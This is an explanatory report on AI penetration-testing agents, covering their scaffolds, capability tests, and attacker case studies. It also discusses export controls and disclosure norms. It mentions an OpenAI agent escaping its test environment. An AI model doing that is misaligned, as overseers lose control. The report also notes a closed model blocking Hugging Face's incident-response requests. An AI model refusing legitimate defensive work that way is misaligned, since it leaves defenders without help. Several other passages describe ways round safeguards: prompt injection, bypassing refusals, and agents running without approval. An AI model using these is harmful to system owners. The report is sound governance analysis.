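# Export Controls, Disclosure Norms and AI Agents for Authorised Penetration Testing

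## What is an AI penetration-testing agent, and why is it called dual-use?

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. People have long done this work by hand, with software tools to help. Since 2023 researchers and companies have built testing agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does much of the work. The model chooses a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The field has grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

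The same agent can also break into a system without the owner's permission. Computer security tools have long had this dual use, and two sets of norms have developed around it: export controls on hacking software, and agreed ways of reporting flaws.

### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is any condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate its security policy, written or unwritten. Programming mistakes cause many vulnerabilities, as do careless settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Security researchers call an exploit a proof of concept if it only demonstrates that the flaw exists.

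The payload is the code an exploit delivers, which runs once the exploit has opened a way in. Officials sometimes use "payload" loosely to mean the exploit itself. Command and control comes afterwards. MITRE's *Command And Control*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the term for the ways an intruder communicates with compromised machines to direct them. Testers may need to communicate with machines in the same way, because a test often continues past the first one.

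Authorised testers also use this vocabulary. A penetration test often involves "real attacks on real systems and data", according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide remains a useful description of the work. An automated vulnerability scanner checks whether a flaw might be present, and a penetration tester confirms the flaw by exploiting it. Red teaming is broader than penetration testing. NIST's *red team exercise* is a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and it assesses the security of the organisation as well as its systems.

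Permission, then, separates a test from a crime. Testers and owners normally write it down before work starts, in a document called the rules of engagement. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines this document as giving the test team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. The scope of the permission is the systems, methods and times it covers. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for professional testers, warns that testers who neglect this stage risk legal trouble and unhappy customers. NIST also says that when a client supplies a list of internet addresses to attack, testers should verify that the addresses belong to the client, who cannot give permission for someone else's systems.

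### Model, scaffold and tools

An LLM alone only produces text. With early systems such as PentestGPT, as He and colleagues describe them, a person still had to type the suggested commands and relay the results to the model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) traces the move from these "copilots" to agents that execute the steps themselves. Agents can do this because of their scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and access to a target. The tools are mostly those human testers already use, such as network scanners, exploit collections and a command line.

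The agent starts from a prompt that specifies the task, the available tools and the operational constraints (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, 2026). A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold also has to store findings and select what to show the model next. Some designs use one model that observes, plans and acts in a loop. Others divide the work among specialised agents for reconnaissance, exploitation, validation or reporting (T Y and Nath, *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, 2026).

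A scaffold can be as small as the 630 lines of Python published in *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026). That scaffold has a planner, which keeps a list of tasks, and an executor, which receives one task at a time. The executor issues commands to a Linux machine inside the target network, reads the output, corrects its mistakes and returns a summary. The scaffold then discards that executor, and the planner revises the list and starts another. The scaffold logs every prompt, command and result. It runs and stores its logs on a separate computer so that the agent cannot alter its own code or records.

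Happe and Cito ran Cochise against a practice network of Windows servers, five times each with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With each model, the agent took over at least one of the network's three domains (groups of accounts and machines under common management) in every run, and all three in three of the five runs. It compromised about 38 accounts an hour with Opus, at a cost of $21.35, and about 16 an hour with Gemini, at a cost of $1.75. The sample is small, and the rates varied widely between runs. Happe and Cito also liken the target to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized business.

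They conclude that the offensive ability of such a minimal agent comes from the model and not from their code. That seems right for strong models, though the scaffold still matters. In pilot runs, an even simpler scaffold from software engineering gained a first foothold in the practice network but did not progress to a multi-stage compromise. Earlier work also found that more elaborate scaffolds help smaller models. Still, an operator can change the agent's abilities by replacing the model long after the tool-maker has finished. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) treats this as a break with older tools.

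Responsibility for an agent is split among at least three roles. The tool-maker builds the scaffold, the model developer trains the model, and the operator runs the agent against a target. One company may fill more than one role.

### An authorised test from start to finish

Gannet is a fictional penetration-testing agent. Harrow, a small American company, wrote its scaffold, which normally sends prompts to a closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers and offers only over the internet. A consultant operates Gannet for a parcel company that wants to know whether an outsider could reach its customer records.

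NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. No testing happens during planning, when the client signs rules of engagement. These put the web shop and its servers in scope, exclude the payment processor's systems, limit the work to night hours and forbid copying real customer data. The consultant checks who owns the addresses. She can write the limits into the prompt, but they work there only as long as the model follows them, so few consultants would rely on the prompt alone. She can also set them in the scaffold as a list of permitted addresses, so that the software blocks commands aimed anywhere else. Happe and Cito call the scaffold the natural place for safety constraints because every action the model requests has to pass through it.

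Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which Gannet tries to find out which of the client's machines respond, what services they offer and which software versions they run. It compares the results with public databases of known flaws and with what the model learned in training. Suppose one server runs an outdated component that may have a vulnerability.

In the attack phase, Gannet tries to prove it. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, so the agent returns to the discovery phase and looks for the next weakness from its new position. NIST draws this as a loop between the two phases. The attack phase is also the riskiest for the client, since an exploit can crash a server and repeated password guesses can lock employees out of their accounts. The consultant might require Gannet to wait for her approval before any such step.

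Reporting starts with logs kept throughout the test and ends with a document that describes each vulnerability, rates its severity and recommends repairs. If a careless setting caused the vulnerability, the parcel company can resolve the matter by correcting it. But if the flaw is in a commercial product, every other customer may have it too, and someone has to tell the manufacturer.

### Four ways to release the same agent

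Harrow can give other people access to Gannet in several ways, and the one it chooses determines who can still refuse, monitor or stop a particular use.

Gannet's developer can publish the scaffold as source code, as Happe and Cito did with Cochise. Anyone can then read the code, copy it and delete the list of permitted addresses. The developer can also sell a packaged product that customers install on their own computers under a contract. Or it can run Gannet on its own servers, while customers name their targets and receive reports over the internet. Amazon has sold its testing agent, AWS Security Agent, as a hosted service since March 2026.

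The remaining way is to release a model with downloadable weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If Harrow took a freely available model, trained it further on records of past tests and posted the result, it would become a model developer as well as a tool-maker. The weights do nothing without a scaffold, but Cochise's small size suggests that needing one is not much of an obstacle.

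| Release form | Tool-maker's control after release | Model developer's control after release | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold as source code | Almost none; can stop publishing updates | Can monitor, refuse or cut off use if the operator picks a closed model; otherwise none | The code, its safety limits, the choice of model and the target |
| Packaged product | Chooses customers; can enforce a contract and withhold updates | As above, if the product calls a closed model | The installed copy and the target |
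| Hosted service | Can check customers and targets, log every command and end a run | Can refuse or cut off the tool-maker's account, if the model is closed | The request and the target, within the service's rules |
| Downloadable weights | None over other people's scaffolds | Almost none; cannot recall copies | The model, the scaffold and the target |

The rows can combine. An operator who runs Gannet's published scaffold with its published weights depends on others only for hardware. Cochise lets the operator switch models easily, while the current PentestGPT is built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and works only with Anthropic's models, so Anthropic keeps some control over its use. Developers of open-weight models often train them to refuse harmful requests, but Happe and colleagues note that users can bypass or remove that training. Closed models don't guarantee authorised use either,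 since their developers see the prompts but not the signed permission, and the developers' own abuse reports describe people who got past the safeguards.

### Two senses of "dual-use"

In export law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military or security uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls on dual-use items, applies the label to certain items related to "intrusion software" in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). In the rules, intrusion software means software designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections in order to extract or change data or alter a program's execution. BIS justified the controls by saying that such tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks. The label applies to the item itself, and officials ask what it was designed to do before they ask where it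 is going and who will receive it.

In research ethics, "dual-use" has a wider meaning and covers work that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The phrase "dual-use research of concern" comes from the life sciences, where it referred to research that someone might misuse for biological warfare. The label prompts researchers and their institutions to ask, usually before publication, who could use the work and for what. Happe and Cito write that all offensive security research, including their own, is dual-use. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article from the AI security company Irregular, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a standard collection of exploits. Attackers and defenders regularly use both, and Irregular holds that only the operator's intention decides whether the outcome is good or bad. This is slightly too simple, because Irregular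 also acknowledges that some requests lean heavily towards harm. For example, a request for code that encrypts large parts of a file system usually points to ransomware.

The export-control and research-ethics senses of "dual-use" do not always cover the same risks. A ransomware gang has no military purpose, but it is a central concern in research ethics. Permission matters in both senses. An exporter cannot use the main US licence exception for these tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use them on systems without authorisation from their owner or operator.

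### What the older norms are for

Export controls are meant to keep dangerous tools from people who would use them to spy or sabotage, by letting a government decide whether a tool may go to a foreign recipient. Coordinated disclosure is meant to reduce the adversary's advantage while a vulnerability is being fixed, as CERT/CC describes it. Whoever finds the vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

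Export control assumes that an official can describe what an item does. Disclosure assumes a particular flaw and someone able to fix it. The second assumption has already failed at times. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* recalls a warning that carefully altered inputs could fool every machine-learning classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard technique, which left no single vendor to call. Gannet does not fit either assumption well. Its abilities depend on a model that its operator may replace next month, and Harrow did not build it around any particular flaw, so there is no one manufacturer to warn before release. The question is whether norms made for fixed tools and single flaws can govern this kind of agent.

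## What do agents change compared with earlier testing tools?

Security testers used automated tools for decades before anyone connected one to a language model. Happe and colleagues argue that those older tools were broadly predictable and that agents are not. They describe three kinds of indeterminacy: in an agent's behaviour, its impact and its users.

Agents are less predictable than earlier testing tools because a language model chooses each step partly at random. Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, and any explanation the model generates afterwards may be made up. Nessus, a widely used vulnerability scanner, runs the same checks each time and usually returns the same results.

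An agent's impact is indeterminate because it has no built-in target. Its developer gives a model a general goal and a set of tools instead of writing an exploit for one known flaw. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to test. Outsiders can also redirect an agent through indirect prompt injection, for example by hiding text on a website it scans that tells it to attack somebody else.

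It is unclear how many people use agents or how skilled they are. Testers used to train for years and learn the profession's ethics as they trained, but a customer who pays for a language model by usage can run tests without doing either.

Happe and colleagues find a precedent for each property in an older tool:

| Tool | Behaviour | Impact | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program malformed input to make it fail | Open: nobody knows what it will find | Limited: it produces findings, not break-ins | Limited: it needs a defender's infrastructure |
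| Nessus in a power plant | Limited: fixed checks | Open: a scan can upset fragile equipment | Limited: few people have access |
| Metasploit | Limited: a curated set of exploits | Limited: the operator picks the target | Open: people can run exploits they could not write |
| Testing agent | Open | Open | Open |

When a tool is unrestricted in one respect, other limits can compensate. For example, a scan might damage a power plant, but few people can reach the plant's network, and the rules of engagement restrict those who do. Happe and colleagues argue that no such limit remains with an agent.

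### Is the combination new?

The older tools were arguably less limited than the table suggests. Free fuzzers run on an ordinary laptop, so they were never available only to well-equipped defenders. Metasploit's collection grows whenever somebody writes a new module, and a successful exploit can give the operator full control of a machine, after which the impact depends on what the operator chooses to do. But a person still had to choose the exploit, aim it and interpret the result, which limited how many people could complete an attack.

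An agent may be more like a human tester than a scanner. Good testers improvise, so no client could list their actions beforehand. Clients accept this because they know who the tester is and have a contract. The number of testers is also limited, because each one takes years to train. An agent improvises in much the same way, but anyone who has its files can copy it.

The combination does seem new among tools, although its three parts are not equally new. Software that picks its own next step is a different kind of tool from a scanner. The increase in users is mostly a change of scale, since Metasploit already let people use exploits without writing them. That increase still matters where a norm depends on there being few capable people to persuade or supervise.

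Measurements confirm that agents behave unpredictably. When Happe and Cito ran Cochise with Claude Opus 4.7, it compromised an average of 38 accounts an hour, plus or minus 20. An earlier version of Cochise was also unpredictable. According to their replication report, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), the researchers set each model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where they could. They still had to repeat runs, up to six times for a model, before two in a row produced no new lead and no new account.

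### The model-swap problem

Suppose Harrow had published Gannet's scaffold in early 2025, when the best model it could call found a few weak passwords and then got stuck. Harrow judged the agent too limited to help a criminal. In 2026 a stranger changes one line of configuration to call a newer model, and the same code takes over a company network. If the model's developer upgrades the model without changing its name, even that configuration change is unnecessary.

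The swap can also defeat safeguards. Gannet's scaffold blocks commands aimed at addresses outside the client's list. A stronger model might break into a permitted machine and connect from there to a forbidden one, and every command the scaffold checked would be addressed to the permitted machine. Happe and colleagues use a similar thought experiment, in which a tool-maker installs the best safeguards available and a later model gets round them in a way nobody could have foreseen. They conclude that the tool-maker still contributed to the harm but the case for blaming it is weaker.

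That conclusion depends heavily on the claim that nobody could have foreseen what later models would do, which fits a scaffold from 2023 better than one from 2026. Tool-makers today know that users will plug in next year's model, though they may not know what it will do.

The Cochise prototype comes closest to a measured case. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) showed that its first version could compromise accounts on the practice network with the models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Happe and colleagues report that the prototype's results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 after stronger models arrived around November 2025. The scaffold also changed between versions, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the model. Happe and Cito nevertheless attribute the jump to off-the-shelf models and call it especially concerning.

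In its report on AI as an attacker, the US defence contractor Booz Allen describes an index that scores models on what they do in a live environment. The index uses network traffic and machine logs because a model's own account of its success may be wrong. Of the 18 models tested, only Claude Mythos completed the break-in. A low-cost scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the others, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A new model therefore strengthens every scaffold already published, just as a good scaffold strengthens models that looked harmless when their developers tested them. Neither the tool-maker nor the model developer can determine how dangerous the combination will be by testing only its own part.

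### How capable the agents have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. It requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

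AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design has been through a security review. Its builders planted no route in, so a model has to find an unintended one (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

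GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, as Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, and there was no security team to notice an intruder during those five hours. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was still not easy. In response to the result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

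Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on attacks against actual software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

AISI tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

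All the leading results come from closed models, whose developers can still refuse a user, so it matters how long downloadable, open-weight models take to reach the same ability. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

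On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the range evidence weaker because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track during a long task.

The models differed more in price than in ability. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In a later joint assessment, reported on AISI's blog, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, also trails the leading US closed models.

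If the lag held, someone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities during the first half of 2027. AISI warns against that extrapolation because its comparison does not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Still, the lag is short compared with the time it takes to make laws, and people could use a published scaffold with such a model on the day it was released.

### Agents in attackers' hands

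On 1 July 2026, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig described what his team believes to be the first ransomware operation run from end to end by an AI agent. His report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), takes its title from his name for the attacker. The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom demand.

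The speed of the corrections is Clark's best evidence that no person was typing. After a failed login, the agent worked out the probable cause, deleted the faulty account and created a working one in 31 seconds. Its code also contained long comments explaining its choices, which people seldom write in commands they will use once. Clark counted more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code. But his team never saw the agent's instructions and does not know which scaffold it used or where the administrator password for the second server came from.

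The attack was also botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address matches an example in Bitcoin's documentation, and the model may have copied it from there. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel points out in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. His reading is compatible with Clark's. If an unskilled operator can wreck a production server, that supports what Happe and colleagues say about users.

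The intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry came to light because the attacker left a server open. Hunt.io and Diachenko recovered 585 files from it in July, including stolen credentials and logs from the attacker's AI agent (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). The operator ran Hermes, a popular open-source agent released in February 2026, in a mode that skips all requests for human approval. Such requests protect a careful operator from accidents, but an attacker can turn them off or approve them.

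The five logs that Hunt.io and Diachenko describe show the Hermes agent looking for ways to gain higher privileges and searching files, including personnel records, on machines the attacker could already reach. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that Hermes largely drove the operation. The logs do not show how the attacker first got in, and the researchers found no sign that data had left the ministry. News coverage, including a report by The Record, relies on the same evidence.

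Other investigators have found similar operations:

- Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an operator had joined Hermes to a DeepSeek model. Given one task, the agent picked a recent Langflow flaw, downloaded a public exploit, listed 84 possible targets and found one that was vulnerable.
- Trend Micro found leaked conversations between an attacker and an AI agent that helped compromise six Mexican government bodies in the nine days from 27 December 2025. Some of the intrusions ended in data theft.

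The evidence is weaker for two published tools made specifically for security testing. HexStrike AI connects language models to many security programs. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on underground forums were discussing its use against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment. The same month, another company, Straiker, warned about Villager, a testing agent from a Chinese group. Users had downloaded Villager about 10,000 times in two months. The forum boasts and download count are reasons to worry, but neither report documented a confirmed victim.

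Hermes is a general-purpose agent, not one built for penetration testing. A rule that covered only testing agents would have missed the Thai case and the one Unit 42 found. The attackers relied mainly on publicly known flaws. This fits the abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Happe and colleagues reviewed, in which attackers used models to speed up familiar work and rarely to invent new attacks.

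Investigators, however, learned about the Thai and Mexican operations because the attackers left their own servers exposed. More careful attackers would be missing from the record, so these cases are weak evidence of what skilled groups do with agents.

### Do attackers or defenders gain?

Happe and Cito suggested in 2025 that agents could open up penetration testing to organisations that cannot afford it. This is plausible, because the agent Cochise costs about $21 an hour to run even with the more expensive model. A small charity or town council could pay that, although someone would still have to set the agent up and read its findings.

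Finding flaws only helps if somebody fixes them, and organisations that could not afford a test often cannot afford the repairs either. CSIS, a Washington think tank, therefore asks in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* for money and technical help for small businesses, water systems and open-source projects, as well as open-source security tools. OpenAI has announced $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for similar groups over six months, beginning in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Much of that is credits for OpenAI's own products, so it will probably cost the company less than $1 billion.

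Well-staffed defenders have already benefited. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and it credits Claude Mythos Preview with 271 of the fixes in a single release. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, switched to one while investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent that had left its test environment. Safeguards in the company's preferred closed model had blocked its requests for help.

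Happe and colleagues nevertheless expect attackers to gain in the short term. An attacker needs one way in, while defenders have to find and repair many flaws without breaking anything. Clark adds that agents make it almost free to try every old flaw against every neglected server.

In the individual cases, the outcome seems to depend on how quickly a defender can act. Mozilla had engineers ready to repair hundreds of flaws in a month, while JadePuffer's victim had left a database's administrator login open to the internet.

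## What do export controls on intrusion software cover?

Governments began to restrict exports of hacking tools in 2013, when their main worry was repressive regimes using spyware. Those controls, amended in 2017, still apply to testing tools. A company can generally send an exploit abroad without a licence, but it may need one for software that builds or delivers exploits, or directs them once they are running.

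### How spyware sales led to a control list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 42 by 2019, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. It replaced Cocom, the Cold War body through which seventeen Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc and China. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes Wassenaar as much looser than Cocom, whose members could block one another's exports. Wassenaar's members agree only on the lists, by consensus, and each government then writes its own law and decides its own licences. Russia and Ukraine are members, but China and Israel were not when the paper was written.

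Sales of surveillance technology drew attention during the Arab uprisings. In 2011, reporters found that the French company Amesys had sold internet-monitoring equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. In 2012, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified FinFisher, spyware from the British-German company Gamma, in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Human rights groups pressed for export controls, and France and the United Kingdom proposed them (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*).

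In December 2013 the members added two kinds of item to the dual-use list. The first is equipment that searches traffic across a national internet backbone for particular people. The second, which is relevant to penetration testing, is a set of tools and know-how related to "intrusion software".

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of intrusion software has two parts, and a program must meet both. The first covers how the program gets past defences, and the second covers what it does to data or other programs.

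| Clause | What it covers | Where it is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed or modified" | The maker's purpose; a possible use is not enough | Most countries do not define the phrase |
| To avoid detection by monitoring tools | Hiding from antivirus products, firewalls or intrusion detection | Many ordinary programs also run unseen |
| Or to defeat protective countermeasures | Getting past protections such as sandboxes, which confine a program, or the random placement of code in memory | A stolen password defeats neither of these |
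| And (a) extracts data, or modifies system or user data | Spyware that copies messages; ransomware that encrypts files | Nearly all software handles data, so this clause excludes little |
| Or (b) changes a program's standard execution path to run outside instructions | The classic exploit, which makes a program run an attacker's code | Attackers can exploit many web flaws and logic errors without running any code of their own |

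The members exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, programs that track lost equipment, and hypervisors, which let one computer run several operating systems.

Security researchers quickly objected that clause (b) was too broad. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that it describes ordinary engineering. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, changes the execution path of programs so that engineers can repair or monitor them. BlackICE, an early firewall for Windows, used a similar technique to install itself. Ruohonen and Kimppa worry that the definition could also cover firewalls and vulnerability scanners.

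These readings give too little weight to the first half of the definition. An antivirus product extracts data from a computer, but it is not designed to hide from antivirus products. The objection is stronger where a defensive product must bypass an operating system's protections to work, because then only the maker's intentions distinguish it from an attack tool.

The definition is also too narrow in places. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that an attacker who exploits a logic error may never need to run outside instructions. Clause (a) covers some of those attacks, but only if the software also evades monitoring or defeats a countermeasure, and a program that logs in with a stolen password and copies a database might do neither.

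### Exploits are not on the list

Having defined intrusion software, the Wassenaar members did not put it on the list. They listed the things people use to make and run it. The US versions of the entries are:

- **4A005**: systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- **4D004**: software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.
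- **4D001.a**: software for developing or producing anything in those two entries.
- **4E001.a**: technology for developing, producing or using such items.
- **4E001.c**: technology for developing intrusion software itself.

The 4 stands for computers, A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, which here means specific technical information. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text of the list, still had the same wording for 4D004 in August 2026.

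Under these entries, a researcher in Texas who writes an exploit for a router does not need a licence to send the code to a colleague in Germany. If she has also built private software that delivers exploits and controls the machines afterwards, that software may fall under 4D004. Her unpublished notes on how to write the exploit may fall under 4E001.c, even though the exploit does not.

*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, reports that the drafters were targeting the software on a spyware company's servers that creates infections and sends them instructions. The drafters told the group that they left out malware itself because controlling it would stop researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples.

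Bratus and colleagues reply that researchers no longer work mainly by sharing samples. They say researchers now exchange tools and recipes that automate the work, including programs that generate exploits, and that these are what the members listed. This objection is better than the one about Detours because the text of 4D004 includes the word "generation". It also matters more for testing agents than for most older tools, since an agent can write exploits itself.

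BIS said in its February 2022 FAQ that the entries cover penetration-testing products specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that fits the definition. They do not cover port scanners, packet sniffers, or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. BIS added that a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools would not be controlled. Exporters should be careful with that answer, because the definition also includes software that defeats protective countermeasures.

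Another FAQ answer sets out a more lenient treatment than the entries suggest for payloads that are themselves intrusion software and can also deliver or direct other intrusion software. BIS treats such a program as intrusion software, which keeps it off this part of the list. Military exploits, however, may fall under the State Department's stricter arms rules.

### The failed US draft and the 2017 amendments

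Some members applied the 2013 changes immediately, but American officials have to write each change into US regulations. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), their first attempt, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS would normally have refused licences for items that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor does not yet know about. It could also have demanded the relevant source code.

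BIS caused particular alarm with one sentence that counted "proprietary research" on computer flaws, and on ways to exploit them, as controlled technology. A security company that kept its research private could read that sentence as describing its whole business.

BIS expected the draft rule to cause less disruption than its wording suggested. It said that most of the products already fell under encryption controls and that it planned to issue broad licences. But the draft would have removed the encryption exception that many of those products relied on, so companies had to trust BIS to issue licences it had not yet written.

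BIS received almost 300 comments. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe some of the situations commenters raised. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have to wait for a licence before warning the company. A victim of an attack might also need a licence before giving an infected machine to a foreign forensic specialist. Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against them.

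Campaigners could want to stop spyware sales and still think the US draft would hurt the people who defend against spyware. Human rights groups had helped to get intrusion software listed in 2013. Two years later, Human Rights Watch signed joint comments on the draft with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would ask the other members to delete them. The members kept the controls but agreed three changes, which they published in December 2017:

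- "Command and control" replaced broader wording about operating intrusion software or communicating with it.
- Technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response came out of the controls.
- Software limited to basic updates, installed with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, came out too.

The disclosure exclusion answered the most damaging complaint by letting researchers explain an exploit to the affected vendor immediately. The new wording on command and control should also help people whose tools only exchange data with captured malware. But the members kept the word "generation" in the text, so the objection about automatic exploit generators still applies.

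### The US rule, step by step

BIS tried again with *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim rule that took effect in March 2022, and issued the final version that May. The FAQ was published between the two versions, so parts of it are out of date. An exporter has to work through several questions to determine whether to apply for a licence, and many exports don't require an application.

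#### Has someone published it?

US export regulations do not cover published software or technology, however dangerous. The exclusion applies to open-source tools that independent researchers commonly use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes courses that a university or company offers to the general public, and research intended for publication may also be excluded as "fundamental research". Selling private code to many customers does not make it published.

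#### Is it for disclosure or incident response?

The rule defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. It defines incident response as exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The recipient might be a software developer, a network administrator, an emergency response team or the organiser of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

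Technology shared for these purposes is not controlled under entry 4E001, even if the recipient works for a foreign government. This exclusion does not cover tools. A researcher could explain an exploit to a foreign state's response team without a licence under these entries, but could need one to send the team the software that delivers it.

Commenters asked BIS to also exempt information that researchers share when nobody is repairing a particular flaw. BIS declined, saying that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques or the names of vulnerable products, was never controlled. This leaves no exemption for researchers who privately exchange exploit-writing methods without fixing a flaw or planning to publish.

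The exclusions may cover a training exercise that teaches staff to find and repair weaknesses, but they do not cover teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw for an offensive operation.

#### Does it use encryption?

Many commercial testing products fall under 5D002, the older entry for encryption software, rather than 4D004, because they encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. BIS keeps them there as long as the encryption works and users can access it. If the manufacturer removes the encryption, the product can move into 4D004. The parts of the source code that handle intrusion can also fall under the newer entries when a company exports them separately.

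A hacking tool can count as an encryption product because it protects its own messages. Encryption products have their own licence exception, called ENC. Under the interim rule, an exporter might have avoided the ban on knowingly supplying tools for unauthorised break-ins by adding encryption to them. BIS prevented this in May 2022 by adding the same ban to ENC for network penetration tools and some related items, a change the FAQ does not cover.

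#### Does License Exception ACE apply?

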